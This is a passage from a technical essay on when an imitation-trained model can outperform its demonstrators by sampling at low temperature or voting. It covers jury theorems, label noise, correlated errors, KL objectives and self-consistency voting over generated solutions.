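A literal vote, which draws $K$ independent answers from the imitator at temperature 1 and takes the most frequent, also depends on the difference $p_1-p_2$. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that the vote returns the mode with probability at least $1 - (m-1)e^{-K(p_1-p_2)^2/2}$. The table compares what each method needs to return the mode 99% of the time when there are two outputs. The number of draws comes from the bound, so fewer may be enough.

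| Top two probabilities | Usual temperature | Zhang and colleagues' temperature | Draws that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 15 |
| 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.073 | 83 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 922 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.0087 | 0.0044 | 23,026 |

The gap also matters for training. When it is narrow, small errors in the imitator's estimates of the two probabilities can put the wrong output ahead, and lowering the temperature then amplifies the mistake.

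The two temperature scales are easy to confuse. In the running example, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives the right answer only 58% of the time at temperature 1, less often than any of the demonstrators, and reaches 2/3 only when the temperature is lowered to about 0.48. In their experiments they label temperature 1.0 the "original distribution", which is true of the usual formula but not of the one in their proofs. Proposition 2 holds for either formula, but the same value of $\tau$ generally gives different distributions under the two.

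### One demonstrator who slips at random

A vote can help even when there is only one demonstrator. Proposition 3 of Zhang and colleagues concerns someone who knows the best output for every input but sometimes slips. With probability $\eta$, where $0 < \eta < 1$, this person picks uniformly at random from all $m$ outputs. Otherwise they pick a best output, choosing evenly if there are $b$ of them. Their probabilities are

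$$\text{each best output: } \frac{1-\eta}{b} + \frac{\eta}{m} \qquad\qquad \text{each other output: } \frac{\eta}{m}$$

The best outputs are always more probable than the others, so the mode is one of them and earns the highest possible reward. The demonstrator sometimes picks a worse output, so it earns less on average. By Proposition 2, sampling at any sufficiently low temperature beats the demonstrator.

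Suppose there are four options, one of them right, and the demonstrator guesses at random 80% of the time and otherwise picks the right one. It then picks the right option with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.2. The demonstrator scores 0.4, while an imitator that has learned these probabilities scores 0.57 at temperature 1/2, 0.84 at 1/4 and 1 at 0. Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the demonstrator's own attempts, which the right option wins because the errors are split among the other three.

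Real slips tend to cluster on tempting mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) allow for this by assuming that no single output receives more than a fraction $c$ of the slips. If there is one right output, it has probability at least $1-\eta$, and any wrong output has at most $\eta c$. The right output is therefore the mode whenever

$$\eta(1 + c) < 1$$

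If every slip lands on the same wrong answer, then $c = 1$ and the demonstrator must slip less than half the time. If no wrong answer receives more than a third of the slips, the demonstrator can slip up to three quarters of the time.

Long tasks add a separate difficulty, because one error can spoil everything after it. Sriraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the number of recorded demonstrations needed to match the error-free demonstrator grows exponentially with the number of steps. In their example, the task is to add 31 numbers and write out the intermediate results. The demonstrator had a 20% chance of an error at each token (a short unit of text), and everything after the first error was random. Even at one token per number, only about one recording in a thousand would be free of errors. A model that imitated the recordings learned nothing useful. Another model, which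 wrote its own answers at temperature 0 and learned from what the same noisy demonstrator would have done at each step, reached perfect accuracy. Proposition 3 can therefore be relied on for single answers, but over long sequences the learner may never see enough good examples to find the mode.

### Evidence from noisy labels

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues found the same effect with mislabelled images several years before Zhang and colleagues' paper. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), they trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding up to 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Some random labels are right by luck, so at the highest noise level 11 of every 101 labels (10.9%) were correct, while each wrong digit accounted for 9.9%. A perfect imitator that used plain sampling would therefore be right 10.9% of the time. But a classifier's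 accuracy normally counts only its most probable label, which amounts to sampling at temperature 0, and the best network reached 91% accuracy.

They also made some wrong labels more common than others, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. Proposition 2 predicts this, since the outcome depends only on which label is most common.

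The network needed more data when the gap was smaller. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 noisy labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. A rough calculation from the voting bound above explains the increase. The number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. With $\alpha$ random labels per clean one, the gap is $1/(1+\alpha)$, so the total number of labels should grow with $(1+\alpha)^2$ and the number of clean ones with $1+\alpha$. Going from $\alpha = 10$ to $\alpha = 50$ should then require 4.6 times as many clean labels, and Rolnick and colleagues found a factor of 5. The close match may be partly luck, because the bound is about repeated votes on one input, while a network pools evidence from similar images.

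Later work identified the exact limit for evenly spread errors. Suppose a label is wrong with probability $\nu$, and the errors are divided equally among the other $K-1$ classes. The right label is the most common as long as $1-\nu > \nu/(K-1)$, which simplifies to $\nu < (K-1)/K$. For ten digits, fewer than 90% of the labels can be wrong, and the noisiest data in the 2017 experiment had 89%. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that certain neural networks reach the best possible accuracy at any noise level below this limit, given enough data. For label errors in general, they conjecture that methods that use the noisy data will outperform methods that ignore it.

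### When the vote picks the wrong answer

If too many demonstrators share an error, the most common answer is wrong, and lowering the temperature reduces the chance of giving the right one, eventually to zero. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) shows that a vote over more and more samples converges to the model's most probable answer, so drawing more samples doesn't help either.

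Voting may usually hurt on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) examined votes over repeated answers from two small language models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Voting hurt on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. How often a model repeated an answer was also a poor guide to whether that answer was right.

Still, a vote can lower accuracy on most questions and raise the average. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.6 on 40% of questions, where it is the mode, and 0.1 on the rest, where it isn't. Plain sampling scores 0.30 on average, and always choosing the mode scores 0.40. Accuracy falls only slightly on each question where the mode is wrong, because the model was rarely right there, and the proposition depends only on the average.

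The vote can also fail when most of the probability is on good outputs, if it is split among them so that a bad output is the most likely single output. Suppose three equally good outputs have 20% each and one bad output has 40%. Sampling at temperature 1 gives a good output 60% of the time. This falls to 43% at temperature 1/2, 16% at 1/4, and zero at temperature 0.

*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) gives the general condition. If $m$ valid answers share a total probability $\rho$ equally, and one invalid answer has the rest, the invalid answer wins when $\rho/m < 1-\rho$, or

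$$m > \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

If valid answers evenly share 60% of the probability and a single wrong answer has the rest, the wrong answer wins the vote once there are two valid ones. At 90%, it takes ten. This problem doesn't arise in Proposition 3, even with several best outputs, because the proposition assumes that slips spread evenly over all outputs. Splitting probability among good answers does harm only when the errors are more concentrated than the good answers.

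This is common in language because one answer can have many wordings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even when they mean the same thing. On a multiple-choice question, a model may therefore give the right option too little probability because some went to synonyms that aren't listed. They correct for this by adjusting each option's score for how likely its wording is in the task generally.

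*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) notes that synonyms cannot change the choice if the total probability of everything off the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the top two options have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 and everything off the list totals 0.05, the runner-up would still lose even if it gained all 0.05.

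When the wordings are known to be equivalent, adding up their probabilities before choosing solves the problem, even without knowing which answer is right. Two equally good chess moves are harder to group, because doing so requires first judging how good each move is.

Zhang and colleagues tested language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, and found that lower temperatures improved their scores. For one of the scores, another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. This gives credit for a correct answer with unusual wording, but it doesn't pool the votes for different wordings before the answer is chosen. The experiment also didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training data, so it supports using low temperatures but doesn't test whether the models beat their demonstrators.

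### Training objectives that favour the mode

Some training methods try to concentrate the model on common answers during training, so that it needs less sharpening afterwards. Minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the imitator is from the mixture. Reversing the roles of the two distributions gives the reverse KL divergence:

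$$\text{forward: } \sum_y \bar f(y)\ln\frac{\bar f(y)}{f(y)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_y f(y)\ln\frac{f(y)}{\bar f(y)}$$

Forward KL heavily penalises an imitator that gives almost no probability to something the demonstrators do, while reverse KL heavily penalises one that does things they almost never do. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. If the learner can represent only one direction with some spread around it, it averages the two under forward KL and hits the obstacle, but settles on one side under reverse KL.

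This sharpening occurs only when the learner cannot represent the mixture exactly. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) point out in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that if it can, both objectives have the same optimum, the mixture itself. Reverse KL therefore cannot replace a lower temperature for a perfect imitator. When the learner cannot match its source, forward KL leaves it more random than the source on average, while reverse KL usually makes it less random.

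In an experiment in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), a small language model learned from a larger one. Switching from forward to reverse KL raised the small model's average accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 34.3% to 42.7%, and its answers became less varied.

With several teachers, reverse KL can let one teacher nearly veto an answer that most of them favour. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, consider a student that minimises its average divergence from each teacher separately. Forward KL again leads to the mixture, but reverse KL leads to a rescaled geometric mean of the teachers' distributions. Suppose two teachers give the right answer to a yes-or-no question probability 0.9, and a third gives it 0.0001. The mixture gives the right answer 60%, so it wins the vote, but the rescaled geometric mean gives it only 17%.

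## How to check that the demonstrators' errors cancel

At temperature 0, an imitator answers correctly whenever the right output has more total support than any single wrong one. If $y^*$ is the right output for an input $x$, the condition is

$$\sum_i g(i \mid x)\, f_i(y^* \mid x) \;>\; \sum_i g(i \mid x)\, f_i(y \mid x) \quad\text{for every wrong output } y$$

If the reward is 1 for the right output and 0 for any other, the imitator's score is the fraction of test inputs that meet this condition, ignoring ties. The imitator beats the best demonstrator if that fraction is higher than the best demonstrator's accuracy.

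The demonstrators' errors can cancel in two ways. The demonstrators may err on different inputs, so that most of them are right on any given input. Or many of them may be wrong on the same input but give different wrong answers, so that no wrong answer gets many votes.

In the running example, A, B and C are each wrong about a different kind of question, and the vote is always right. Now suppose that B is wrong about the same kind as A:

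| | Kind 1 | Kind 2 | Kind 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Vote | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Each demonstrator is as accurate as before, but the vote's accuracy drops from 1 to 2/3 and the gain is gone. If questions of kind 1 had more than two options, and A and B chose different wrong ones, the three answers would tie. Picking one at random would be right a third of the time, which would raise the vote's average accuracy to 7/9.

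More overlap between errors can make the vote less accurate than each demonstrator. Suppose each of the three pairs of demonstrators is wrong together on a different sixth of the questions, and all three demonstrators are right on the remaining half. Each demonstrator still scores 2/3, but the vote scores only 1/2. When three demonstrators each score 2/3, their vote can be right anywhere from half the time to always, depending on how their errors overlap.

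### Condorcet's jury theorem

The simplest assumption is that errors overlap only by chance. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the consequences in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement. An odd number $n$ of people vote between two options. Each is right with the same probability $p > 1/2$, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

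$$\sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

which rises with $n$ and approaches 1. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.432$, so the majority is right 65% of the time. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculate that this rises to 75% with 11 voters and 98% with 101. If each voter is right less than half the time, the majority's accuracy falls towards zero instead.

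The theorem compares the majority with a typical demonstrator, but the best demonstrator may be much more accurate. Suppose one demonstrator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, all independently. Their majority is right 79% of the time, so the best demonstrator would do better alone. About thirty of the 60% demonstrators would have to vote alongside the best one before the majority became more accurate than it. Giving skilled demonstrators more weight would help.

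### Errors that scatter over many options

List and Goodin extended the theorem to plurality voting among more than two options. If voters choose independently and each is more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one, the chance that the right option wins approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. By the law of large numbers, the vote shares approach the underlying probabilities, so the right option ends up with the most votes.

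The speed depends on the gap between the right option and its closest rival. These are some of List and Goodin's results, with ties counted as failures:

| Chance of voting for the right option | Chance of voting for each wrong one | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.40 | 0.35, 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
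| 0.35 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

A group of a hundred people who are each right 35% of the time can be almost as reliable as a group of a hundred who are each right 60% of the time, if the first group has five options and spreads its errors among the wrong ones. When errors are spread evenly and there are $m$ options, being right more than $1/m$ of the time is enough for each voter. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) makes the same point about groups of small language models answering open-ended questions, where there are many ways to be wrong.

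The voters in these theorems correspond to demonstrators, not to training examples. Someone with a fixed opinion casts the same vote however often they write it down, so ten million sentences by three people may contain only three opinions on a question. More data from the same people helps the imitator count those votes accurately but does not add new ones. If a demonstrator makes random mistakes, however, each repeated answer works like a separate vote.

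### One informed demonstrator in ten

Proposition 4 of Zhang and colleagues takes scattering to an extreme. The inputs divide into $k$ kinds, and demonstrator $i$ always gives a best output on kind $i$ but picks uniformly at random from all $m$ outputs on every other kind. If each input has one right output and the demonstrators have equal weight, the mixture gives

$$\text{the right output: } \frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{km} \qquad\qquad \text{each wrong output: } \frac{k-1}{km}$$

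The random guesses add equal probability to every output, and the informed demonstrator adds $1/k$ to the right one. The right output is therefore always the most likely, so by Proposition 2 the imitator beats every demonstrator at any sufficiently low temperature. The test must include at least two kinds of input, because with only one kind, one specialist would already be perfect.

With ten specialists and twenty outputs, the right output has an average probability of 14.5% across the specialists, and each wrong one has 4.5%. If the kinds of input are equally common in the test, each specialist scores 14.5%, as does the imitator under plain sampling. Lowering the temperature raises the imitator's score to 35% at $T = 1/2$, 85% at $T = 1/4$ and 100% at $T = 0$. The imitator can therefore beat every specialist when only one in ten knows the right output for each input, provided that the rest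 guess at random.

The result is fragile, because people who don't know an answer rarely guess evenly among twenty options. If the other nine share one wrong belief, the wrong answer gets 90% of the vote and the right one gets 10%. Even if only two share a wrong belief and the other seven guess at random, the wrong answer still wins, with 23.5% of the vote to the right answer's 13.5%.

Even a weak shared preference for one wrong output can keep errors from cancelling. Suppose each of the nine uninformed demonstrators chooses that output with probability $q$ and otherwise guesses evenly among the rest. It becomes the most likely output once $q$ exceeds about 16%, compared with 5% for a random guess. In practice, it is therefore worth checking what uninformed people tend to say, as well as whether an informed minority exists.

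### The denoising experiment

The demonstrators' errors were also scattered in the denoising experiment by Abreu and colleagues, where 100 demonstrators who each knew 20% of the facts were enough for the model to reach over 80% accuracy at temperature 0. The researchers varied the number of demonstrators but kept each training set at 10 million paragraphs. The model did much better than any single demonstrator only when there were enough of them.

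A simple calculation shows why the number of demonstrators matters. Suppose no two false versions of a fact ever coincide, and the imitator breaks ties at random. The true version then wins whenever at least two demonstrators know it, and has a $1/n$ chance if only one does:

| Demonstrators, each knowing 20% of the facts | Expected accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
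| 20 | 0.93 |
| 100 | above 0.999 |

The trained model fell short of this ideal, perhaps because some false versions coincided or because it did not learn the vote counts exactly. False versions are more likely to coincide when there are few entities of the right type to choose from. At a coverage of 0.2, with errors spread evenly, the true answer gets the most votes only if there are more than five possible answers. On yes-or-no facts, the same demonstrators' vote would nearly always be wrong.

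Abreu and colleagues describe the number of demonstrators as a proxy for uncorrelated errors. But they always drew each demonstrator's errors independently, so the experiment varied the number of demonstrators but not the correlation between their errors. A direct test would keep the number of demonstrators at 100 and increase the proportion of false beliefs they share. Krestnikov's comparison of random errors with a single consistent false rule comes closer to this test.

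Zhang and colleagues varied the noise in a smaller simulation. Five demonstrators sorted random points into ten classes, each using the correct rule with independent random changes to its coefficients. A model trained on 10,000 of their labels beat the best of them when the changes were large and the temperature was low. But larger changes make the demonstrators less accurate as well as more diverse, so the model could have won partly because the demonstrators were weaker.

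### Questions that mislead everyone

People can make the same mistake without communicating. For example, two writers who have never met may repeat an error from the same textbook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes such as shared evidence, concepts, methods, and conditions like noise or heat.

One way to allow for this is to assume that the demonstrators are independent on any particular question, but that their chance of being right, $p(x)$, varies from question to question. On yes-or-no questions, the vote of a very large group is then right wherever $p(x)$ is above one half and wrong wherever it is below. A version of the jury theorem proved by Dietrich and Spiekermann reaches this limit. It means that demonstrators with the same average accuracy can produce very different votes:

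| Chance that a demonstrator is right | Average | Vote of a very large group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 65% on nine tenths of the questions, 15% on the rest | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 90% on three fifths of the questions, 15% on the rest | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 100% on half of the questions, 20% on the rest | 0.60 | 0.50 |

If the demonstrators are equally good, the imitator beats them in the first two cases, ties in the third and loses in the fourth. The result depends on how many questions mislead the average demonstrator. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) similarly proves that shared causes of error put a permanent floor under a vote's error rate exactly when they can make the voters less accurate than chance.

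### The effective number of voters

A correlation gives a rough idea of how much independent information a group contains. Record a 1 each time a demonstrator is right and a 0 each time they are wrong, and let $r$ be the average correlation between two demonstrators' records. If $n$ demonstrators are each right with probability $p$, the variance of the share who are right is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr)$$

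as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. For independent voters, the variance is just $p(1-p)$ divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voters whose share would vary as much:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.1$, 10 voters count as 5.3 independent voters, 100 count as 9.2 and 1,000 count as 9.9. The effective number never exceeds $1/r$, however many people vote. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found the same kind of limit for numerical estimates, where a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

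To estimate $r$, give the demonstrators a set of questions with known answers. For each pair, let $p_i$ and $p_j$ be the fractions each gets right and $p_{ij}$ the fraction both get right. Their correlation is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij} - p_i p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}}$$

and $r$ is the average over all pairs. If two demonstrators each get 60 questions out of 100 right, we would expect both to be right on 36 if they were independent. If both are right on 42, the correlation is $0.06/0.24 = 0.25$.

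When all the demonstrators answer the same questions and are about equally good, there is a shortcut for finding $n_{\text{eff}}$, the number of independent voters they count as. If $p$ is their average accuracy and $V$ is the variance across questions of the share who are right, then $n_{\text{eff}} = p(1-p)/V$. For example, if 20 demonstrators are right 60% of the time on average, and the share who are right has a standard deviation of 0.2, they count as $0.24/0.04 = 6$ independent voters.

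Agreement between demonstrators can't replace $r$, because demonstrators also agree when they are both right. Two independent demonstrators who are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them. Measures of overall disagreement, such as the entropy Zhang and colleagues calculate for chess moves, have a similar limitation because they don't separate errors from right answers.

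With many options, $r$ also does not show whether the errors scatter. One can check this by taking the questions that two demonstrators both get wrong and counting how often they give the same wrong answer. If each question has $m$ options and errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the two answers should match about $1/(m-1)$ of the time. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, likewise measure the variety of answers separately from the correlation between errors. In their tests, the two measures roughly coincided on multiple-choice questions but differed on open-ended mathematics, where wrong answers scattered over many numbers.

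### What the effective number leaves out

Two groups with the same $r$ can have very different votes. Suppose 1,000 demonstrators are each right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with $r = 0.1$. Ten independent voters would be right 73% of the time, if they broke ties at random. The actual vote depends on where the correlation comes from:

- If the questions vary smoothly in difficulty (following a beta distribution), the vote is right about 74% of the time, so the effective number is a good guide.
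- If everyone copies the same person on a tenth of the questions, and they vote independently on the rest, the vote is right 96% of the time. It is right 60% of the time when everyone copies and nearly always otherwise.

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) uses this kind of copying to show that the effective number does not limit what a vote can gain. In the modified running example, the effective number instead overstates the gain. A and B have a correlation of 1, and each has a correlation of $-1/2$ with C, so the average is zero, as it would be for three independent voters. Independent voters would score 74%, but this vote scores 67%. The review *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that no single number captures the effect of correlation without further assumptions about its structure.

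Anyone who has the demonstrators' answers to questions with known truth can avoid this problem by counting the votes on each question and checking the winning answer against the truth. The effective number is more useful for judging whether more demonstrators of the same sort would help. If $r$ is 0.1 and there are already 100 demonstrators, adding another 900 would raise the effective number by less than one.

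Correlations can be much higher than 0.1 when the demonstrators are language models. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) examined majority votes among three trading calls made by language models. If the calls had been independent, the majority would have been right 64.9% of the time, but it was right only 59.9%. The correlation was 0.96, so the three calls were equivalent to only 1.03 independent voters.

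Bertalanič and Fortuna found that, on a set of hard multiple-choice questions, thirty copies of one model debating each other gave no more variety of answers than a single copy. The copies already agreed almost completely before the debate began. Changing how they communicated did not remove this limit, but combining models from different families did. A dataset generated by one model under many names may therefore contain little more variety than the answers of a single demonstrator.

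### A large study of human crowds

For *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* (2019), Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues collected about 510,000 answers from 1,707 people to 1,000 questions in 50 domains, from dog breeds to country populations. The crowd's answer was the most popular option (a plurality vote) for questions with a list of options, and the median for numerical questions.

The crowd got 72% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with an expected 25% from random guessing. On single questions, it ranked only at the 60th percentile of individuals on average, partly because of ties. If 70% of people get a question right and the crowd does too, they all rank at about the 65th percentile. But over a domain of 20 multiple-choice questions, the crowd ranked at the 87th percentile on average, because individuals who did well on some questions did badly on others.

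In a typical domain, some people still outscored the crowd, so it did not beat its best member. But twenty questions is a short test, so the top score partly reflects luck. If 100 people each had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the best of them would get 15 or 16 right. A fairer comparison would pick the best person on one set of questions and test them against the crowd on another.

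The crowd did better in domains without consistent experts. When people estimated retail prices, few were reliably better than the rest, and the crowd's rank rose from the 62nd percentile on single questions to the 94th over the whole domain. When people estimated the populations of countries, some did well throughout, and the crowd's rank rose only to the 75th percentile.

Simoiu and colleagues also showed some participants the crowd's current favourite answer before they responded, which lowered the crowd's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 72% to 67%. When the first few answers were poor, later participants tended to follow them and the crowd did not recover. Showing participants the three most recent answers had no significant effect. Demonstrators who have read the prevailing view before writing may therefore give an imitator fewer independent votes than their number suggests.

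## Where to take the vote when an answer is a sequence

The results so far treat an answer as a single choice from a list. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each choice changes the distribution for the next. The probability of a whole sequence $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ is the product

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This leaves three places to take a vote:

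- A token vote favours the most probable next token at every step. Lowering the temperature in the usual way does this, and at temperature 0 it becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the top token.
- A sequence vote favours the most probable complete sequence.
- An answer vote samples many complete solutions, ignores the working, and returns the most common final answer. Its usual name is self-consistency.

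Voting on tokens, whole sequences or final answers is the same when the answer is one token with no working. The earlier result was that low temperatures beat the best demonstrator exactly when the mode does. For longer answers, this still holds for votes on whole sequences and final answers, as long as the temperature acts on their total probabilities. Under a token vote, the limit at temperature 0 is the greedy sequence, which may not be the mode, so the greedy sequence has to beat the best demonstrator instead.

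### When the three votes disagree

Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has six equally likely continuations, so each sequence starting with A has probability 0.1. B has one continuation, so its sequence has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding picks A, but the most probable sequence starts with B.

The answer vote depends on where the sequences end. Let the sequence that starts with B end in the answer 15:

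| Final answers after A | Total for 12 | Total for 15 | Greedy decoding | Sequence vote | Answer vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six are 12 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| Four are 12, two are 15 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 12, two times in three | 15 | 15 |
| 12 and five others, all different | 0.1 | 0.4 | any of the six | 15 | 15 |

The answer vote does well when many different solutions lead to the right answer and the wrong solutions give different wrong answers. The sequence vote needs only the single most probable solution to be right, even if other solutions add little probability to its answer.

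The token and sequence votes agree when one sequence has a probability above one half. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) proves that greedy decoding then finds this most probable sequence. Every opening part of the sequence is at least as probable as the whole, so it also has a probability above one half. At each step, the sequence's next token therefore has a conditional probability above one half, which makes it the greedy choice. Long answers rarely have a sequence this probable. Even if every token has a probability of 99.9%, the probability of the whole sequence falls below one half at 693 tokens.

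### Sharpening whole sequences

A softer version of the sequence vote raises the probability of each complete sequence to a power $\alpha > 1$ and rescales:

$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

This looks like sampling at temperature $1/\alpha$, but Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that lowering the temperature for each token gives a different distribution. To see why, compare the weight that each method gives to a first token $v$, which can have many continuations $c$:

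$$\text{token by token: } p(v)^\alpha \qquad\qquad \text{whole sequences: } \sum_c p(v,c)^\alpha = p(v)^\alpha \sum_c p(c \mid v)^\alpha$$

Sharpening whole sequences adds a second factor, which is small when the continuations are spread out. With $n$ equally likely continuations, this factor equals $n^{1-\alpha}$. In the example with $\alpha = 2$, A gets a weight of $0.36 \times 1/6 = 0.06$ and B gets $0.16$. Sharpening whole sequences therefore lowers A's probability from 60% to 27%, while sampling each token at temperature 1/2 raises it to 69%.

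There are too many possible sequences to add up all their probabilities, so Karan and Du use a method that needs only ratios of probabilities. It starts with a draft, picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps either the old or the new version, with a bias towards the one the sharpened distribution favours. After enough rounds, the drafts follow that distribution closely. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the method generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

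Their main tests used base models, which have mostly learned to predict text and are the closest large-scale equivalent of a pure imitator. These are the scores of one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a version that had further training by reinforcement learning for comparison:

| | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
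| Low temperature for each token | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpened sequences | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Sharpening sequences did best of the three methods that need no further training, but lowering the temperature for each token already gave most of the gain.

The advantage may not extend to harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) tested the same method on three base models. On MATH-500, it scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than sampling each token at temperature 0.6. In eight attempts per problem, one model solved 400 of the problems at least once with sharpening and 408 without it, so the gain came mainly from solving the same problems more reliably. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, the same model scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems and 13.8% on the 2025 problems with sharpening, compared with 16.7%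 and 13.3% with greedy decoding. Each year has only 30 problems, so these differences are noisy, but they show no consistent gain.

### Voting on final answers

If $z$ is the working and $a$ the final answer, the support for $a$ is its total probability over all possible working:

$$m(a \mid x) = \sum_z p(z, a \mid x)$$

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) treats self-consistency as the limit of raising these totals to ever higher powers. In the example, if all six of A's continuations give the same answer, sharpening the totals has the same effect as using a low temperature on the first token. If all six give different answers, it has the same effect as sharpening whole sequences.

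The right answer needs only a plurality, as in a vote among demonstrators. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives the example of 20 responses, eight of them correct. The right answer loses only if nine or more of the other twelve give the same wrong answer, and ties if exactly eight do.

The original experiments used up to 40 solutions per question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that voting raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

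An answer vote can do far better than a sequence vote on the same samples. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) compared ways of choosing among 40 solutions from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. On GSM8K, picking the most probable solution was right 42.8% of the time, while picking the most common answer was right 90.2% of the time. The gap was smaller on a set of science questions, where the two methods scored 56.3% and 65.2%. One reason for the gap is that a short solution has fewer probabilities to multiply, which tends to make its total probability higher. Huang and colleagues found that picking the most probable solution sometimes lowered accuracy because it favoured short responses with too little working.

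Voting can score lower than sharpening whole sequences when answers are hard to match. In tests by Arzhantsev and colleagues, a vote over 32 solutions raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on MATH-500 from 80.6% to 92.0%, while sharpening whole sequences lowered it to 76.2%. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Qwen3-4B scored 26.6% with ordinary sampling, 27.4% with the vote and 30.3% with sharpened sequences. Two correct programs are rarely identical, so the vote splits between them, as it does between different wordings of one answer. Their own method samples several lines of reasoning and then writes one answer from tokens that all of them support. On another programming test, it scored up to 93.9%, compared with 88.4% for the vote. Most models in these comparisons had training beyond imitation, so the results are better evidence about voting methods than about beating demonstrators.

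Combining the two kinds of sharpening can be worse than voting alone. Suppose three right solutions have probability 0.2 each, one wrong solution has 0.3, and the remaining 0.1 is spread over many others. The right answer has a total probability of 0.6, so it wins an ordinary answer vote. Raising each solution's probability to the fourth power before the vote gives the right answer a weight of $3 \times 0.2^4 = 0.0048$ and the wrong answer $0.3^4 = 0.0081$, so the wrong answer wins.

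Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this in practice. They drew eight solutions per problem and compared an equal vote with one that weighted each solution as this kind of sharpening would. The weighted vote did worse in seven of nine combinations of model and test, and in the worst case accuracy fell from 34.1% to 15.7%. In one setting they examined closely, sharpening raised the average probability of a right solution from 43% to 46%, but the right answer's average lead over the most probable wrong answer fell from 13 points to minus 7. With only eight solutions of very different probabilities, one probably carried most of the weight, which would make the weighted vote close to a sequence vote.

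### The right answer must already be there

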